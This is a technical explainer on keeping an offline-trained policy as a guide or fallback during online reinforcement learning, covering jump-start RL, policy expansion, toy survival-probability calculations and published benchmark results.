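# Keeping an offline-trained policy as a guide or fallback during online reinforcement learning

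## Why keep the old policy at all

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them. An agent can learn by acting, or from a record of how another controller or a person acted, such as the logs of a heating controller or the movements of a person steering a robot arm. Many projects first train the agent on the record, which is inexpensive and harms nobody, and then let it act and continue learning. An agent that did reasonably well after training on the record often does much worse for a while once it starts to act, and sometimes it stays worse.

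Some designs deal with this by freezing the old policy, training a new one beside it, and letting the new one take over only at some times or in some states. The agent can still get worse even though the frozen policy cannot, because the agent's results depend on which policy acts and when.

### States, policies and critics

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon H is the maximum number of steps in an episode.

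A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, so that π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards. J(π) stands for the expected return of policy π, the average it would earn over very many episodes, and this is what "performance" means below. (Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, which short episodes can do without.)

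For a given policy, the value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward, and Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The agent has to estimate these values, and a learned estimate of Q is called a critic. Actor-critic methods train a critic together with a policy, called the actor. Training moves the critic's estimate for each step toward the reward received plus the critic's estimate for the next step, and it shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated Q. Because the critic is trained partly on its own estimates, an error about one state can spread to the states that lead to it.

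Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own data, and what it gathers depends on its current policy. Even a decent offline policy may need online training. According to *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025), such policies are often suboptimal and fail in states that the data do not cover. More computation on the same data may not help, because the dataset can lack the information needed to tell a better policy from a worse one. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem as most serious when the policies differ only in their long-range effects.

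### What goes wrong at the switch

An old policy can get worse when online training pairs it with an untrained critic. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a method where the old policy acts first in each episode and a new one finishes it, reports a small experiment that shows this. The team trained a policy to medium performance, then used it as the starting actor for actor-critic learning, with a critic whose weights were random. Anyone who inherits a policy without a value function starts from this position. The actor's performance decayed. An earlier account, *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022), describes the task as getting a simulated "ant" robot through a large maze, and reports that performance dropped immediately and did not recover.

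The actor learns only from the critic's ratings, and an untrained critic's ratings are unrelated to which actions work. Each update therefore pushes the actor in an arbitrary direction. Because the actor's weights hold the only copy of the old skill, these updates erase it.

This was a harsh test, and the obvious repair is to train the critic for a while before it influences the policy. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed such a "burn-in" period, during which the policy stays fixed until the critic's error falls below a threshold. Uchendu and colleagues also reran their experiment with a critic warmed up on 100,000 steps of the old policy's behaviour, and regarded that as a stronger baseline for their own method. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deliberately skips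 offline critic training and instead warms up a fresh critic for 10,000 steps on the recorded data, which takes about 30 seconds. The resulting agents mostly match or beat conventional ones, though training can become unstable without the warm-up.

In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized critics on six simulated manipulation tasks, using the same pretrained policy with both. Pretraining the critic brought little or no benefit, and on several tasks it hurt performance. However, their algorithm never uses the critic's gradients to update the base policy. Instead, a small extra network proposes bounded edits to the base policy's actions, and the agent executes whichever candidate action, edited or unedited, the critic rates highest. An untrained critic therefore does not necessarily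 ruin fine-tuning. In the maze, the critic's errors directly altered the only copy of the old policy, which is probably why the damage was permanent.

A trained critic doesn't guarantee a smooth start either. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) trained agents with pretrained actors and critics online on a simulated kitchen task, without keeping the offline data. With two standard algorithms, the success rate fell to near zero and never recovered. With a third, designed for fine-tuning, it fell and recovered, but struggled to get past its starting level. Zhou and colleagues call an initial drop from which the agent may recover "unlearning", and damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible "forgetting".

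One explanation is that offline algorithms often assign deliberately low values to actions missing from the data. When the agent tries these actions online, the critic builds its new targets from those low values, and the underestimates spread. By the time online training has corrected the critic, the actor has lost the skill it learned offline.

*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) describes nearly the opposite problem. The critic may greatly overestimate the value of a state that never occurred in the data, because it was never trained on that state. If the agent strays there once, the next update raises the estimated value of the action that led there, and the agent keeps choosing that action until enough poor returns correct the mistake. Both errors can occur, in different algorithms or even in different states. Either way, the critic is least reliable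 in the states the agent has just begun to visit online.

Better methods shorten the bad period but don't prevent it. Zhou and colleagues let the frozen policy act for the first 5,000 steps and only collect data. They then start training the actor and critic, and the critic can adjust using fresh experience from the old policy. The agent's performance still dips, but it recovers quickly. On a real robot arm, it went from 13 successful peg insertions in 20 to 20 in 20 after 18 minutes. A brief dip is well worth that improvement when the task is inserting a peg. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital's heating and cooling system, where the existing controls waste energy but keep the wards comfortable. An agent that makes patients cold for a week while learning to save energy has failed, no matter how well it performs later.

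### Four uses of an old policy

An offline-trained policy can serve online learning in at least four ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The simplest way to use the old policy is to copy its weights into a new network and continue training. The two policies behave identically at first, but nothing keeps the new one close to the old one after that. The maze experiment used the old policy in this way. The new policy can also lose its skill in some states before others. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, found that a fine-tuned policy gets worse in states it doesn't visit early in fine-tuning, even if it behaved well there before. For example, an agent that spends its first weeks practising the opening of a game may have lost the ability to play the middle by the time it gets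 there.

Another use is as a **penalty**, a term in the training objective that grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the old policy's. The distance is usually measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that in Video PreTraining, a 2022 project by Baker and colleagues, training without the penalty collapsed after some early progress, which the project's researchers blamed on forgetting. A frozen copy of the old policy is kept only for this comparison and never chooses an action, so the penalty can make bad actions less likely during training but can't block one that the new policy is about to take.

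As a **guide**, the old policy acts first and brings the agent to useful states, and the new policy continues from there. As a **fallback**, the old policy takes over when the new policy's proposed action looks too risky or too poor. In policy expansion, both policies propose an action at every step, and the critic's ratings weight the choice between them. This is closer to a fallback than a guide.

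The old policy can still act only if it is kept as a guide or a fallback. A *retained policy* is an old policy that is frozen but still available during online learning, and the *new policy* is the one that trains beside it. The *handover rule* is the test or schedule that decides which of them acts. The behaviour that results from all three is the *composite policy*, and the patients in the hospital would be subject to this policy.

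The four uses can overlap. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the old policy acts alone for a few thousand steps and afterwards serves only as starting weights. Residual reinforcement learning, which adds a small learned correction to each of a frozen policy's actions, doesn't fit neatly into any of the four, because the frozen policy contributes to every action but never chooses one alone.

### Why freezing is not enough

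Freezing the weights of the retained policy, π₀, fixes how it responds to any given state, so its expected return J(π₀) stays the same as long as the environment does. But the agent gets this expected return only if π₀ makes all the decisions. Once the new policy makes some of them, the return also depends on how good those actions are and which states they lead to. J(π₀) is an average over the situations that π₀ itself reaches, so it doesn't guarantee good performance in situations created by another policy, where π₀ may choose poor actions.

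Experiments support this and show that freezing is well worth doing. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that contain a model of the recorded behaviour and lose access to the recorded data when online learning begins. If the model keeps training by imitation, it imitates the agent's own recent and rather narrow experience, and the old behaviour fades. Freezing the model prevents this. On a task with two cubes, success after a million online steps was 0.85 with immediate freezing and 0.40 without freezing. On a task in which an ant robot plays football, the figures were 0.71 and 0.19.

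In one of their algorithms, though, a separate, faster actor chooses the actions, and a training term pulls it toward the frozen model. When Islam and colleagues removed that term, success fell to zero. The frozen model still had the old behaviour, but it was of no use because nothing connected it to the agent's actions.

Tying the agent more tightly to the old policy does not always solve the problem, even in residual learning, where the frozen policy supplies most of each action and the designer scales the learned correction down, typically to about a tenth. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, began such training with an untrained critic. On their hardest task, inserting a peg from the side, learning failed entirely unless the agent had first collected data with the frozen policy alone. Without those data, the critic's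 errors shrank briefly and then diverged, and apparently even small corrections in a wrong direction are enough to ruin a precise movement.

Wang and colleagues report much the same result for designs in which the old policy can still act. They tested policy expansion, a KL-penalty method and other algorithms, starting from near-optimal offline policies, and every algorithm lost performance in at least one of the two environments.

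### A robot that must survive ten steps

A toy example helps quantify such losses. A robot that survives 10 steps earns a reward of 1 at the end. If it falls at any point, the episode ends and it earns nothing. The expected return is therefore the probability of surviving all 10 steps.

The retained policy survives each step with probability 0.98, independently of earlier steps, so its expected return is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.817. The new policy, still untrained, survives each step with probability 0.90, which gives an expected return of 0.90¹⁰, or 0.349. Each step taken by the untrained policy instead of the retained one multiplies the chance of success by 0.90/0.98, a loss of about 8 per cent, even if the retained policy's weights are frozen.

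The **early shortfall** is the return lost, relative to running the retained policy alone, while the new policy is still learning. If μₖ is the composite policy in episode k, the loss in that episode is J(π₀) − J(μₖ), and over a learning period of K episodes

early shortfall = [J(π₀) − J(μ₁)] + [J(π₀) − J(μ₂)] + … + [J(π₀) − J(μ_K)].

If the designer simply puts the new policy in charge, it at first earns 0.349 per episode where the retained policy would earn 0.817, a loss of 0.468. Over a hundred episodes without any learning, the new policy would succeed about 35 times and the retained policy about 82 times. The loss shrinks as the new policy improves, to 0.218 per episode at a survival rate of 0.95 per step and to 0.080 at 0.97. At 0.99 the new policy earns 0.904, more than the retained policy, which is the reason for training it.

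Other measures in the literature are based on the worst moment. Wang and colleagues take the difference between the lowest online return and the offline policy's performance, as a fraction of the latter. In the three-regimes study, Li and colleagues define a "stability" score as the largest drop below the offline level, which is the better of the pretrained policy's performance and the average return in the dataset. Two learners can rank differently by depth of drop than by total loss. For example, one robot might spend 20 episodes at the untrained level of 0.349 and then match the retained policy, while another stays at 0.97 per step for 500 episodes before it catches up. The first loses 57 per cent of its performance at the worst point and has an early shortfall of 9.4, whereas the second never drops by more than 10 per cent but has an early shortfall of about 40. A warehouse that counts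 dropped parcels would prefer the brief collapse, but a hospital would prefer the longer, shallower drop.

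## A guide that acts first: jump-start reinforcement learning

Jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL) uses the retained policy as a guide that takes the first h steps of each episode, and the new policy takes the rest. Training starts with a large h, so at first the new policy has only the end of the task to learn. As the new policy improves, h shrinks until it reaches zero and the new policy acts alone.

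Uchendu and colleagues built the method for tasks in which rewards are rare. In one, a simulated robot hand has to open a door, and the agent earns no reward until the door is fully open. An untrained policy would have to open it by accident before it could learn anything, whereas a mediocre policy can at least get the hand to the handle. A mediocre guide is therefore enough. Uchendu and colleagues require only that it do better than random exploration and choose its actions from what the agent observes, so it could be a hand-written script or a live human demonstrator.

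### The algorithm

The designer chooses a decreasing sequence of handover steps H₁, H₂, …, Hₙ. The new policy starts either with random weights or as a copy of the retained policy. For each value of h in the sequence, the agent repeats four operations:

1. It runs an episode in which the retained policy chooses the first h actions and the new policy chooses the rest.
2. It adds the whole episode to its data.
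3. It updates the new policy and the critic with some standard learning algorithm. JSRL does not prescribe one.
4. From time to time it evaluates the composite policy. If the average return reaches a threshold β, it moves on to the next, smaller h.

The new policy has fairly little to learn at each stage. When h falls from 50 to 40, it can already finish the task from the states that the guide reaches at step 50, so it only has to learn the ten steps that lead to such states.

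Uchendu and colleagues set H₁ to the average number of steps the guide needs to solve the task, and divided it into n equal stages. The new policy takes the last H₁/n steps even in the first stage, so an untrained policy affects performance from the first episode. They chose n by starting with one stage per step, lengthening the stages until the agent got stuck on one, and then using the smallest n that still worked.

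The implemented handover rule also differs from the published one, which tests the composite policy against a fixed β. According to one appendix, h falls when a moving average of the new policy's performance has risen over a few evaluations, which take place every 10,000 steps in the maze and robot-hand tasks. According to another, h falls when the composite policy's moving average comes close enough to its own best earlier average. Both versions compare the agent with its own past and never with the retained policy. Under the published rule, setting β just below J(π₀) would give a designer at least a rough check on losses before each handover, but under the implemented rule an agent can pass when its performance has risen to only half of J(π₀).

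Evaluation also has a downside, at least outside a simulator. Testing the new policy without the guide, from the start of the task, puts an untrained policy in full control for every test episode, and a reliable average may need many episodes.

In a variant called JSRL-Random, the agent draws h at random from the list in each episode. This removes the test and the order of the stages, so the new policy has to do most of the task in some of the earliest episodes.

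### What a late handover is worth

The robot that must survive ten steps shows how much protection the guide gives. If the retained policy survives each step with probability 0.98 and the new policy with probability q, the composite policy's expected return is 0.98ʰ × q¹⁰⁻ʰ. The middle column below gives this return for an untrained new policy with q = 0.90. The last column gives the q the new policy would need to lose no more per episode than it does at h = 9.

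| Handover step h | Expected return at q = 0.90 | q needed to keep the loss at 0.067 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.689 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.534 | 0.963 |
| 0 | 0.349 | 0.972 |

At h = 9, the agent scores 0.067 less per episode than the retained policy, which scores 0.817. This loss is a seventh of what it would be if the untrained policy chose every action. But if h drops to 5 before the new policy has learned anything, the loss rises to 0.283. A late handover limits the early loss only if h falls no faster than the new policy improves.

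Using a single q for all steps is a simplification, because JSRL teaches the last steps first. Suppose instead that the new policy survives a step with probability 0.90 before practising it and 0.99 afterwards, and that it needs ten episodes of practice per step. With ten stages of one step each, every handover adds one unpractised step, which the steps already learned partly offset. The return rises from 0.750 in the first stage to 0.822 in the last, slightly above the retained policy's. The early shortfall over the hundred episodes is 3.1, compared with 26.9 for two stages of five steps, if all the improvement comes at the end of each stage, and 46.8 with no guide.

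Short stages are therefore much safer, but Uchendu and colleagues choose n by searching for the longest stages the agent can manage. This makes sense for finishing training soon but is a poor choice if early failures have serious consequences. JSRL-Random is even less safe early on. With h drawn uniformly from 0 to 9 and an untrained new policy, the expected return is 0.527, a loss of 0.290 per episode from the start.

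Changing h can also damage what the new policy has already learned, because it changes the states in which that policy starts. *Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises this problem for on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's latest experience and so can unlearn that policy when the starting states shift. An algorithm that keeps training on old episodes, as Uchendu and colleagues' does, is partly protected. The toy robot example doesn't include this effect, so its figures are probably optimistic.

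### What the theory promises

Uchendu and colleagues also prove that a guide can make learning far faster in the worst case. Their example of a hard task is the "combination lock", from a 1993 paper by Koenig and Simmons. The agent makes H decisions in a row, each between two actions. The right action leads to the next decision, and the wrong one leads to a part of the environment with no reward and no way back. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if it gets all H decisions right.

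An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random choices. If all its estimates start at zero, they stay there until it sees a reward, so until then it picks between the two actions at random. It opens the lock with probability 1/2ᴴ in each episode and needs 2ᴴ episodes on average to open it once. That is about a thousand episodes for H = 10 and a billion for H = 30. Some exploration methods avoid this by favouring actions whose value is still uncertain, but that uncertainty is hard to estimate with neural networks.

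A guide helps if it reaches the states that matter. Let d*ₕ(s) be the probability that an optimal policy is in state s at step h, and dᵍₕ(s) the same probability for the guide. The assumption is that some constant C satisfies

d*ₕ(s) ≤ C · dᵍₕ(s) for every state s and every step h.

The paper states this condition for features of the state, which allows for camera images. With C = 10, for instance, the guide visits each state at least a tenth as often as an optimal policy does. The condition covers only states, so the guide may still choose bad actions in them. This is weaker than the usual condition in offline theory, which also requires the data to contain the good actions.

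The proof works backwards through the task. The guide brings the agent to the last decision, and the agent learns only that decision, by trying actions and recording the return. The agent then fixes what it has learned, lets the guide stop one step earlier, and learns the decision before. In the combination lock, once the guide has brought the agent to the final decision, the agent needs only a couple of tries to find the reward. Each stage is a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision and no later consequences to plan for, which even ε-greedy learners handle well. The result depends on C because errors made under the guide's distribution of states count for at most C times as much under the optimal policy's.

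With S states, A actions and T episodes, the learned policy's expected return falls short of the optimum by at most the order of C · H^(7/3) · (SA/T)^(1/3). The agent therefore needs on the order of C³H⁷SA/δ³ episodes to get within δ of the optimum, and this number grows polynomially with H rather than exponentially. A better bandit algorithm reduces the number of episodes to about C²H⁵SA²/δ².

However, C can itself grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a guide makes each decision in the combination lock correctly with probability 0.9. It reaches the last decision with probability 0.9ᴴ⁻¹, so C must be at least 2.6 for H = 10, about 175 for H = 50 and about 34,000 for H = 100. This is slower growth than 2ᴴ, but the bound is polynomial only for guides whose chance of reaching the good states does not shrink exponentially as the horizon grows.

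At the other extreme, Uchendu and colleagues describe a guide trained to stand still in a small maze. No finite C exists for it. The agent stays in place until the new policy takes over, and until the curriculum ends it may learn more slowly than it would by exploring at random. Because the guide earns no reward, the agent loses none relative to it, so a small early shortfall doesn't show that the agent is learning well.

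The theorem bounds the number of episodes the agent needs, but not the reward it loses during them. One could probably derive a bound on that loss from the proof, since bandit theory does measure reward lost during learning. But the bound would apply to the simplified algorithm in the proof, which learns one step at a time and keeps the later steps frozen. The algorithm in the experiments keeps retraining every step after the handover, and it has not yet been analyzed. Algorithms designed to limit losses, such as StepMix (discussed later), do provide guarantees on them.

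### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Most of the evidence comes from D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with recorded data. Uchendu and colleagues trained a guide on this data with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm that avoids estimating the value of actions missing from the data. They then ran a million steps of online learning and compared JSRL with plain IQL, which continued to train the offline-trained networks. Each score is an average over 20 random seeds, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. The scores were taken at the end of training, so they don't measure any performance lost along the way.

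| Task | Recorded steps | IQL alone | JSRL, new policy from scratch | JSRL, new policy as a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium ant maze ("play") | 100,000 | 32.8 | 86.7 | 22.2 |
| Medium ant maze ("play") | 1,000,000 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Large ant maze ("play") | 100,000 | 2.6 | 36.3 | 0.5 |
| Large ant maze ("play") | 1,000,000 | 62.4 | 62.9 | 72.2 |
| Opening a door | 100,000 | 50.2 | 28.5 | 38.7 |

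The main results are in the fourth column. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, JSRL raised the score from 32.8 to 86.7 and cut the standard deviation across seeds from 32.6 to 3.7. With the full million steps, the advantage disappeared. With only 1,000 steps, neither method learned the medium maze at all. The guide seems to help most when the data are good enough to produce a policy that makes some progress but too limited for ordinary fine-tuning to work well.

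In the last column, where the new policy started as a copy of the retained one, JSRL scored 22.2 in the medium maze, below plain IQL. Both versions used the same guide, so the guide can't account for the whole improvement. Starting from fresh networks evidently mattered a great deal, and the new policy also had the recorded data, which made up a quarter of every training batch. The tables don't include a version with fresh networks and recorded data but no guide, which would be needed to separate the guide's effect from theirs. In the large maze with plentiful data, the order reverses and the copy does best.

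On the door task, JSRL lowered the score from 50.2 to 28.5 and raised the standard deviation from 2.5 to 19.5. Perhaps plain IQL already had a usable policy and critic there, and starting a new policy from scratch lost more than the guide could restore. Copying the networks recovered part of the lost score.

In a separate experiment, a simulated robot arm with a camera had to lift any object from a set of bins. The guide imitated successful demonstrations, and QT-Opt, a standard algorithm, trained the new policy for up to 100,000 steps, with three seeds. With 20 demonstrations, the guide alone succeeded 19% of the time and JSRL reached 91%. QT-Opt stayed at 0% when it had the same demonstrations in its data but no guide. AW-Opt, an algorithm designed for this kind of fine-tuning, averaged 33%, with very large variation. With 20,000 demonstrations, every method succeeded between 92% and 95%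 of the time. When the arm had to pick up one particular object, JSRL reached 54% from 20 demonstrations, compared with 44% for AW-Opt and 29% for QT-Opt.

Even a guide for the wrong task was useful. Uchendu and colleagues used a policy that lifted some object 90 per cent of the time but lifted the required one only 5 per cent of the time, by chance. When this policy guided learning to pick up the required object, the results were slightly worse than with a guide trained for that task and much better than with no guide. This fits the theory, in which the guide must reach the right states but need not act correctly in them.

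In the grasping tasks, JSRL-Random learned more slowly at first than the version with a curriculum but usually ended up close to it. In the medium maze with 100,000 recorded steps, JSRL-Random scored 56.2 and the curriculum version scored 86.7. On a pen-turning task with 10,000 recorded steps, JSRL-Random scored higher, 52.1 to 44.3. Uchendu and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit may come from the states the guide reaches, and less from their order. That may well be right for the final score, but the order matters more for early performance, as the toy robot example shows.

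There is little evidence on how strict the handover test should be. In one large maze, with ten stages and five million training steps, the team varied the tolerance, which is how far the moving average may lie below its previous best when h falls, and the number of evaluations in that average (one, five or ten). With no tolerance, the scores for one, five and ten evaluations were 79.7, 56.7 and 74.8. At 5 per cent they were 51.1, 78.8 and 79.8, and at 15 per cent 56.4, 47.5 and 59.5. The paper concludes that more tolerance lowers the reward because the agent moves on too soon. A tolerance of 15 per cent does look worse, but the averages at 0 and 5 per cent are practically equal (70.4 and 69.9), and each score comes from a single seed.

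Later tests by other teams have had mixed results. *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested JSRL over a grid of stage numbers, tolerances and initial guide lengths, and found poor results throughout and large variation between settings. The paper attributes this to JSRL scheduling the guide by training progress alone, so the guide keeps acting even when the new task leads to states it never saw in training.

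### Earlier ways of handing over

The backward order of learning predates JSRL. The simplified algorithm in the proof is the same as Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, which Bagnell and colleagues published in 2003.

Using an existing controller to get a robot started is older still. In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, Smart and Kaelbling (2002) let a simple program or a person with a joystick drive a robot down a corridor while the learner only trained its value estimates on the observed data. After 30 such runs, the learned policy took over completely. In JSRL's terms, h went from H to 0 at once. The first evaluation after the change was worse than the last one before it. Smart and Kaelbling had noticed the same dip in many tasks and attributed it to the number of new situations the learner met once it was driving. After 35 runs in control, it did as well as one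 of the researchers could with the joystick.

Campos, Sprechmann and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, use a frozen policy at scattered moments instead of at the start. Their method, Behaviour Transfer, begins with a policy that has learned to seek out new situations in Atari games without seeing any score. While a new policy learns to play for points, the frozen one can act in two ways:

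- At any step, with a small probability, it takes over for a "flight" of random length. The lengths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so about 61 per cent of flights last one step and a few last very long.
- The new policy has one extra action, which means "do what the frozen policy would do here". The critic estimates its value like that of any other action.

In tests with three seeds, the gains were largest in games that are hard to explore, where the method almost doubled the median score of the strongest alternative. Flights start regardless of the state, so they don't protect the agent when it reaches a bad one. The agent chooses the extra action based on the state and can still use it after training, whereas JSRL drops its guide.

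### Guides for robots

Large robot models have made retained policies much easier to obtain. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements, and it often partly succeeds at tasks it was not trained for. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Probe, Learn, Distill, which freezes such a model and trains a small network to correct its actions. The frozen model acts alone for a random number of steps at the start of an episode, and then the small network begins correcting it. Finally, the method trains the large model on the successful episodes.

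The frozen model makes the opening moves to create awkward situations, so that the correcting network learns to recover from them. On a real arm, a model trained on the resulting episodes picked up a cube in 30 of 30 trials, compared with 10 of 30 for a model trained on human demonstrations. The model trained on demonstrations often pushed the cube into a corner, where the gripper got stuck. The demonstrations did not include this situation.

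Xiao and colleagues still report an initial drop in performance, even though they bounded the corrections, trained the critic beforehand and collected the first data with the frozen model alone. They also ran JSRL on eight simulated tasks with three seeds. It generally learned quickly but failed to converge on some tasks, while their own method solved all eight. Their version of JSRL lowered h on a linear schedule, whether or not the new policy was ready, which may explain some of the failures.

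*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a jump-start method with no handover. A large model occasionally provides a direction of movement, and a term in the training objective rewards the new policy for moving that way. This guidance stops once returns begin to rise. The method cut the experience needed by more than half in several simulated tasks. But the untrained policy takes every action from the first step, so it lacks the protection that a late handover gives.

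### Guides for language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem also fits the scheme. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next piece of text, and the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct. The model almost never earns this reward on hard problems, so several methods give it the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and let it continue. The prefix serves as the guide's first h steps, although it is usually recorded in advance rather than produced by a policy that responds to events.

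Some of these methods follow JSRL's schedule closely. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) traces the idea to R3, a 2024 method that trains a model to complete solutions from earlier and earlier points. *IRIS* (2026) turns a solution of n steps into n − 1 exercises, ranging from the easiest, which supplies all but the last two steps, to the hardest, which supplies none.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, train on a few fixed prefix lengths together with the original problems. They prove a counterpart to the combination-lock result. In the worst case, ordinary training needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of the solution, while training with prefixes needs a polynomial number, because the model learns the last steps first. In their experiments, training only on problems with prefixes also improved performance on the same problems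 without them. When practice on the end of a task also improves the beginning, h can fall faster than the toy robot example suggests.

Newer methods adjust the handover during training, mainly to keep the attempts informative rather than to limit early losses. The usual training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and learns nothing if all of them fail or all succeed. In *Max Out GRPO Signal*, Beliaev (2026) therefore adjusts the length of the prefixes to hold the success rate near 50 per cent, and withdraws them over the last fifth of training. For a small model, this gave 2.1 times the accuracy of ordinary training with the same computation. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) trains a selector to pick a prefix length for each question.

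Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, apply the same target to programming agents, using prefixes from the agent's own earlier attempts. They replay the start of a successful attempt when the agent mostly fails at a task, and the start of a failed one when it mostly succeeds, so the guide sometimes gives the agent a bad start on purpose. With a 14-billion-parameter model, training reached the ordinary method's best level about twice as fast.

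For the ten-step robot, a 50 per cent target would mean a handover after about four steps while the new policy is untrained. The expected return would be 0.490, compared with 0.750 for a handover after nine steps. Accepting the lower return is reasonable when a failed attempt wastes only computing time.

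## Choosing between the old and the new action at every step: policy expansion

Policy expansion chooses between the retained policy and the new one at every step, so the retained policy can act late in an episode, in states where the new policy is still weak. The retained policy also remains part of the finished agent. A jump-start guide, by contrast, acts only for a set number of steps at the start of an episode, regardless of the agent's state, and is no longer used once the curriculum ends.

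*Policy Expansion for Bridging Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and Yu, 2023) introduced the method to stop early online training from destroying what the agent had learned offline. How much the frozen policy helps early on depends on the critic and on a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours the higher-rated action.

### The rule and the training

The designer trains a policy and a critic offline, freezes the policy, and adds a new one with fresh weights. The critic and the recorded data carry over to the online phase. Each online step then has four parts:

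1. Each policy proposes one action for the current state.
2. The critic estimates Q for both actions.
3. The agent picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), and executes it.
4. The agent stores the result and trains the critic and the new policy on a mixture of recorded and new data.

The number α is called the temperature. With two actions, the probability of taking the new policy's action is

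1 / (1 + exp((Q_old − Q_new)/α)).

The probability of choosing each action depends only on the gap between the two values divided by α. If the gap is much smaller than α, the agent picks each action about half the time. If it is much larger, the agent nearly always takes the higher-rated action. Papers often give the inverse temperature, 1/α, where a higher number makes the agent favor the higher-rated action more strongly.

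Zhang and colleagues derive the rule by finding the split of probability between the two actions that maximizes a standard objective, the expected Q plus α times the entropy. The entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. The choice is kept random because an agent that always took the higher-rated action might never learn that it had misjudged the other one.

In the main version of the method, which uses IQL both offline and online, the new policy learns to imitate the composite policy's actions, with more weight on those that the critic rates above the average for the state. The new policy can therefore pick up good actions from the retained policy. The two networks can have different structures, so the retained policy could be much larger than the new one.

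### What the random choice costs

The robot that must survive ten steps shows how this rule works while the new policy is untrained. At the last step, survival earns the reward of 1, so the exact value of each action is its chance of survival, which is 0.98 for the retained policy's action and 0.90 for the new policy's. Zhang and colleagues followed the IQL paper in using an inverse temperature of 10 for maze tasks and 3 for locomotion tasks. With an inverse temperature of 10, the robot takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e^0.8), or 31 per cent. At 3, the probability is 44 per cent.

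If the new policy acts on 31 per cent of steps, the robot survives each step with probability 0.955, and its expected return is about 0.63. This is an upper limit, because the new policy acts more often at earlier steps, where the gap between the two values is smaller. The gap shrinks because each value is the chance of surviving that step multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest. Working backwards through all ten steps gives an expected return of 0.615, compared with 0.817 for the retained policy alone.

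The table shows the expected return under four rules, all with an exact critic. In the last column, the new policy has improved to 0.99 per step and is better than the retained one.

| Rule for choosing the action | New policy at 0.90 per step | New policy at 0.99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.539 | 0.860 |
| Inverse temperature 3 | 0.560 | 0.860 |
| Inverse temperature 10 | 0.615 | 0.862 |
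| Always the higher value | 0.817 | 0.904 |

At these temperatures, the rule does little better than choosing between the two actions at random, even though the critic makes no mistakes. At the end of training, the retained policy still takes nearly half the steps even though the new one has overtaken it, so the agent earns 0.862 when it could earn 0.904.

These figures depend on the scale of the reward. If finishing earned 10 instead of 1, the gap at the last step would be 0.8, and at an inverse temperature of 10 the robot would take the worse action there about 3 times in 10,000. Its success rate would be nearly the same as the retained policy's. Only the units of reward have changed, so an inverse temperature that protects the agent in one task may give almost no protection in another. Zhang and colleagues tested half and double their usual inverse temperatures, and suggest that the algorithm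 could adjust the setting automatically.

The example is harsh on policy expansion in one respect, because the new policy is equally bad at every step. In a real task, each policy may be better in some states, and a composite policy that chooses well can then beat both. (Choosing by value guarantees an improvement only under certain conditions, discussed later.)

### The experiments of 2023

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks from D4RL, six in ant mazes and nine in which a simulated body has to run or hop. Each method had a million training steps offline and a million steps online, with five random seeds. The alternatives included:

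- learning from scratch, with and without the recorded data;
- continuing to train the offline networks with IQL;
- AWAC and Off2On, two methods designed for fine-tuning;
- Behaviour Transfer and JSRL.

Policy expansion had the best return averaged over all tasks. It beat every alternative on most tasks and roughly matched some of them on the rest. JSRL and Behaviour Transfer were about as good overall as continuing to train the offline networks. JSRL ran on a fixed linear schedule, as in the later test by Xiao and colleagues, so this comparison did not test the version with a performance threshold.

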